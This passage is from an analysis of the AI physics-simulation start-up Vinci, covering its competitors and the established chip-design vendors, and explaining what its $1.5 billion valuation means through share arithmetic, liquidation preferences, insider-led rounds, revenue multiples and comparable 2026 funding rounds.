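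Mistral's move weakens Kabaria's argument that a language-model company can't simply adapt its existing model to physics and would have to go through the same long development as Vinci. He is probably right about the technology, and Mistral agrees that physics models need different architectures and training. But Mistral avoided much of that development by acquiring a company that had already done it. It can now sell physics models together with language models, AI agents and private computing infrastructure.

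Accelerated Understanding, Anandkumar and Jenik's start-up, is relying on a single very large model. If broad training helps as much as the two founders expect, Vinci's specialised model could fall behind even on heat, though the experiments published so far make that look doubtful. Flexcompute, a company in Massachusetts, built its business on newly written conventional solvers that run on GPUs, including Flow360 for airflow and Tidy3D for electromagnetics. Vinci will compete with such solvers when it expands into those kinds of physics, and they will be much harder to beat than decades-old software on an ordinary processor.

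### Will the established companies absorb the advance?

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens already have the customers, the links to other design tools and the sign-off certifications. They can add a faster solver or a pretrained model to software that chip companies already pay for, perhaps at little extra cost. Much of Vinci's benefit for a single design also seems to come from automatic geometry and meshing, which the established companies know well. They could also buy what they lack. Large companies have been paying tens of billions of dollars for engineering software. In the week of Vinci's announcement, Schneider Electric agreed to buy the design-software company PTC for $22.6 billion, as Dina mentions.

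Vinci's technology may not take very long to copy. Kabaria says the founders settled a key part of the architecture in late 2024, and the company launched the product about a year later. A large competitor that knew what to build might take no longer than that, though it would probably have to work out some of the details itself because Vinci has published so little about its method.

However, there are good reasons to expect the established companies to be slow. Kabaria argues that they designed their systems for specialists who run simulations now and then. Adapting these programs for continuous use by ordinary engineers could mean rewriting code that existing customers depend on, and those customers would want every old result to stay the same. Companies that sell licences to specialists also risk losing some of that income if they make simulation so automatic that far fewer specialists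 are needed. Usage pricing might replace the lost income, but that is uncertain.

An independent supplier can also work with every vendor's design tools. Chip companies often combine tools from several vendors, and Vinci reads the standard layout formats that all of these tools produce. Synopsys has less reason than Vinci to make its heat solver work well with Cadence's layout software. A chip company may also want another supplier when it negotiates the price of its next Synopsys or Cadence contract.

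The outcome depends heavily on whether the learned model does something that a good GPU solver with automatic meshing can't. If it does, the established companies will need to develop or buy a similar model, and Vinci has a head start. If most of the gain comes from the automation and the GPU code, the established companies can catch up through ordinary engineering. For the next few years, chip companies may well use Vinci to explore early layouts and an established tool for final approval. That arrangement would suit Vinci only until the established tool became fast enough for the early work too. Chip companies would have to keep that tool for final approval anyway, so they would then have little reason to pay for both.

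## What the $1.5 billion valuation means

Vinci's new investors paid $250 million for new shares. The $1.5 billion valuation is the price of one of those shares multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. It values all of Vinci at a price that a few buyers agreed to pay for a small part of it.

### From a share price to a valuation

Vinci has not published its share count, so the share numbers and price in this example are hypothetical. If the company had 100 million shares before the round and sold 20 million new ones at $12.50 each, investors would have paid $250 million, and all 120 million shares would be worth $1.5 billion at that price. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash the investors put in. The pre-money valuation counts only the 100 million older shares, which would be worth $1.25 billion.

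An unlabelled "$1.5 billion" could be either one:

| | If $1.5 billion is post-money | If $1.5 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | $1.25 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Value after the new cash | $1.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| New investors' share | 250 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7% | 250 ÷ 1,750 = 14.3% |
| Price per share, with 100 million older shares | $12.50 | $15.00 |

Vinci has not said whether the $1.5 billion is a pre-money or post-money valuation. The announcement reproduced by Simplify has only the phrase "valuing the company at $1.5 billion", and Dina doesn't label the figure either. In a single deal list, Axios (2026) gave a pre-money figure for General Intuition, an AI lab still in talks with investors, and a post-money figure for Starcloud, a developer of orbital data centres that had closed its round. An unlabelled figure for a completed round is usually post-money,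 so the new investors probably own about a sixth of Vinci.

The share count normally includes employee options, even those the company has set aside but not yet granted. If 10 million of the 100 million older shares were ungranted options, they would account for $125 million of the valuation although nobody owned them yet.

The size of a round also influences the valuation. Founders rarely want to sell much more than a fifth of their company at once. A founder who wants to raise $250 million by selling only a sixth of the company needs a valuation of $1.5 billion, regardless of revenue. Investors can refuse, but the negotiation often starts from the amount the company wants to raise.

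### Why the other shares are worth less

Multiplying one share price by the total number of shares treats every share as equally valuable, which is almost never true in a venture-backed company. Investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, it lets investors take back their original investment before other shareholders get anything. They can instead convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the proceeds if that pays more.

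Suppose Vinci's new investors own a sixth of the company and have a preference that lets them take back the $250 million they paid, ahead of everyone else, instead of a sixth of the sale price. If a buyer pays $600 million, a sixth would be $100 million, so they take the $250 million. The other shareholders, who own five-sixths of the company, divide the remaining $350 million. If the buyer pays $300 million, the other shareholders divide $50 million. Earlier investors may have first claim on $46 million of that, which would leave $4 million for the founders and employees.

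This protection makes a new share worth more than an ordinary one, so the headline valuation exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose Vinci has an even chance of selling for $2.1 billion or for $150 million. The new investors get $350 million in the good case and the whole $150 million in the bad one. On average they get $250 million, which is what they paid (ignoring the years they have to wait). But the company is worth $1.125 billion on average, and the older shares are worth $8.75 each, not the $12.50 implied by the headline valuation.

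Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. They studied 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and used a financial model to value each class of share separately based on the terms in the companies' legal filings. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion.

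At that average, a reported $1.5 billion would correspond to a fair value of about $1 billion, though Vinci could easily be above or below the average. Some companies in the study had promised investors a minimum return if they went public, which inflates the headline valuation a lot. A start-up with several investors competing for its shares can usually avoid such terms. Vinci has not announced its terms, but American companies file them with the state where they are incorporated, so an outsider could probably look up the new shares' ranking and issue price. The filing might also settle the pre-money question.

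### How independent is the price?

Temasek backs Xora, which led Vinci's previous round, and Kabaria named the two together as "Xora Innovation/Temasek" when Chowdhry asked about funding. So two of the three investors that led the October round were connected to each other and to an existing stake in Vinci.

Earlier backers have ordinary reasons to lead again. They have watched the company for a year and know which customers are happy. If they don't buy in a new round, their ownership percentage shrinks. Founders save months of meetings with new investors, and outsiders tend to get nervous when existing investors stay away. Earlier backers can also use their position to push the price down, so an insider-led round is not always overpriced.

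An insider may lose very little by agreeing to a high price. For example, an insider that owned 15% of Vinci and supplied 15% of the new money, or $37.5 million, would still own 15% afterwards whether the post-money valuation was $1 billion or $1.5 billion. At the higher valuation, it could report a holding worth $225 million instead of $150 million, which would look good to the people whose money it manages. A newcomer investing $75 million would get 7.5% of the company at the lower valuation but only 5% at the higher one, so it would have a strong reason to bargain.

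Advent's investment is therefore better evidence about the price than Xora's or Temasek's. How much better depends on its size, which nobody has published. But an existing investor also benefits from a lower price if it buys a larger share of the round than it already owns of the company, and Xora and Temasek may well have done so as co-leads. I expect the price came from real negotiation, but with fewer independent investors than the list of names suggests.

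AMD Ventures was also a new investor, but AMD has commercial reasons to invest besides the return on its Vinci shares. Nvidia has such reasons for its stake in Synopsys too, but Synopsys, unlike Vinci, is publicly traded, so thousands of unconnected investors price its shares every day.

Three of Vinci's backers, Temasek, Xora and Khosla Ventures, also joined a $450 million round for the robot-training company Rhoda AI in March, according to Axios (2026). Premji Invest led that round.

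Vinci has not published a valuation for its earlier funding, and Axios (2025) listed the $46 million total without one. If the Series A investors paid $36 million for a fifth of the company, a typical stake, they valued it at $180 million. Vinci's share price would then have risen about sevenfold in the 13 months after that round closed.

### How much revenue would justify the price

Investors often judge a software company by dividing its valuation by its annual revenue. No revenue figure for Vinci is public. When Chowdhry asked Kabaria about "funding and/or revenue metrics", he gave only the date and backers of the Series A. But one can work backwards from the valuation. The table uses two customer counts. The first, 20, is Kabaria's target for pilots and assumes that every pilot becomes a contract. The second, 13, assumes that half of them do and that the three manufacturers from December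 2025 stay.

| Valuation ÷ annual revenue | Annual revenue | Per customer, with 20 | Per customer, with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 million | $7.5 million | $11.5 million |
| 20 | $75 million | $3.75 million | $5.8 million |
| 40 | $37.5 million | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |

Two takeovers help show which row is reasonable. Synopsys paid about 14 times revenue for Ansys, which reported about $2.5 billion for 2024, and Siemens paid about 15 times revenue for Altair, which had about $670 million. At those multiples, Vinci would need annual revenue of a little over $100 million to justify its $1.5 billion valuation. But Ansys and Altair were growing by roughly 10% a year, and a much faster-growing company merits a higher multiple. If Vinci had revenue of $37.5 million and doubled it every year, it would reach $150 million in two years, and the same valuation would fall from 40 times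 revenue to 10.

Vinci probably doesn't have $37.5 million in annual revenue yet. That would be more than half a million dollars per employee, less than a year after the company launched its product. The investors are almost certainly paying more than 40 times current revenue because they expect it to grow.

Chip companies negotiate software prices in private, so there is no good public benchmark for a $3.75 million contract. A commercial simulation licence typically costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. For $3.75 million, a company could buy 125 licences at $30,000 each or employ 15 simulation specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads. A large chip company can afford that for a tool used across the company, but it is far more than one team would spend after a successful pilot.

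The investors also need the valuation to rise. If they want to triple their money in five years, about 25% a year, and later funding rounds reduce their stake by a fifth, Vinci would have to be worth about $5.6 billion. At 14 times revenue, the multiple Synopsys paid for Ansys, Vinci would need about $400 million in annual revenue, equivalent to twenty chip companies paying $20 million each. That is almost a sixth of Ansys's 2024 revenue, which came from simulating many kinds of physics for many industries. Simulating heat and warpage alone seems unlikely to bring in that much, so the valuation appears to depend on Vinci expanding beyond chips. Simplify lists this dependence among the company's risks.

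### Similar rounds

PhysicsX is the closest comparison. It raised $300 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion in June 2026, up from almost $1 billion in its previous round, according to Bloomberg Government. The table also lists other companies that use AI for hardware or simulation. Flow Engineering (2026) sells an AI platform for hardware development. Odyssey develops world models, which learn to simulate environments. Dotson (2026) reported its round in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*. Prometheus is Jeff Bezos's industrial AI company, and its figures come from Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026).

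| Company | Date in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Share sold, if post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhoda AI | March | $450 million | $1.7 billion | 26% |
| PhysicsX | June | $300 million | $2.4 billion | 12.5% |
| Prometheus | June | $12 billion | $41 billion | 29% |
| Odyssey | June | $310 million | $1.45 billion | 21% |
| Flow Engineering | September | $50 million | $750 million | 7% |
| Vinci | October | $250 million | $1.5 billion | 17% |

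Vinci's valuation is not unusual among these companies, but it looks more expensive relative to Vinci's size. With about 70 employees, Vinci is valued at about $21 million per employee, compared with $8 million at PhysicsX. Headcount is a crude measure, and a company that sells the same model to everyone should need fewer people than one that adapts its platform to each customer. But PhysicsX's valuation rose by about two and a half times between rounds, less than the threefold growth it reports in booked revenue, so its price may have fallen relative to revenue. Vinci has given investors outside the round no figure for revenue growth.

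These prices aren't independent of each other, either. Temasek led the PhysicsX round and co-led Vinci's four months later. If it was too optimistic about AI simulation in June, it may have made the same mistake in October, and PhysicsX's price would seem to support Vinci's. Valuations were also high across the market. In the week of Vinci's announcement, Shen (2026) reported in *VCs are minting decacorns at a record pace* that the average time for a start-up to reach a $10 billion valuation had fallen by nearly half.

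The takeovers are a better check in one respect, because the buyers paid for every share and for control. Vinci's valuation is about 15% of what Siemens paid for Altair, a company with decades of products and customers.

### The investors' argument

Alek Ferro of Advent argues that hardware is becoming much more complex while the software for understanding it has not kept pace. Karan Mehandru of Madrona says engineers have had to treat simulation as a scarce resource, and Eclipse calls simulation the "dominant chokepoint" in several industries. This implies that engineers would simulate far more if they could do it quickly and without a specialist. To justify the $1.5 billion valuation, Vinci also needs accurate results, a method that works beyond chips, and customers who choose it over the established vendors and pay enough.

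The evidence that engineers want more simulation is fairly good. AI chips are harder to cool, and PhysicsX is growing fastest in hardware for AI data centres, according to Dina's *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation* (2026). Bezos made a similar case for Prometheus, telling Axios that getting from an idea to volume manufacturing can take a very long time. All of these people have a financial stake in the answer, but the customers' two-week waits are a plausible reason to believe them.

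However, companies can run more simulations without spending more on them. Suppose a chip company runs 1,000 simulations a year at $500 each in software, computing and staff time, or $500,000. If Vinci cuts the cost to $5 and the company runs 50,000, it gets fifty times as many simulations for half the money. To bring in $3.75 million from that customer at $5 a run, Vinci would need 750,000 runs a year, or about 3,000 every working day. This is possible, since Eclipse has reported 20,000 runs by one engineer in a day, but few engineers will work at that pace all year.

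Kabaria told Chowdhry that the market includes software, the computing for simulations and the "highly specialized labor" that runs them. This is reasonable, because companies pay for all three. Vinci can capture spending on labour only if its customers employ fewer specialists or avoid hiring more, and they will still want specialists to check a design before manufacture. Spending on computing is harder to capture, because customers run the software on their own machines, which they pay other companies for.

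Demand from chip companies could also fall if the AI hardware boom ended. Vinci's first customers all depend on that boom and would probably cut their budgets at the same time. Those cuts would reach Vinci faster under usage pricing than under annual licences.

Whether $1.5 billion is a sensible price depends on how likely all five steps of the argument are to hold: more demand, accuracy, expansion beyond chips, winning against established vendors, and adequate prices. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. If Vinci were worth nothing otherwise, it would have to be worth roughly $4.5 billion when it succeeded for investors to break even on average. Investors can accept those odds because they own many companies and need only a few to do very well. An employee whose savings are mostly in Vinci's ordinary shares is in a much worse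 position.

Even with good growth, Vinci might not keep its $1.5 billion valuation if buyers start paying lower multiples of revenue. Suppose Vinci reaches $75 million in revenue and buyers by then pay 10 times revenue for such companies. It would be worth $750 million, half of the October figure. In a sale at that price, an ordinary liquidation preference could still let the new investors take back their $250 million, which is a third of the proceeds, although they hold only a sixth of the shares.
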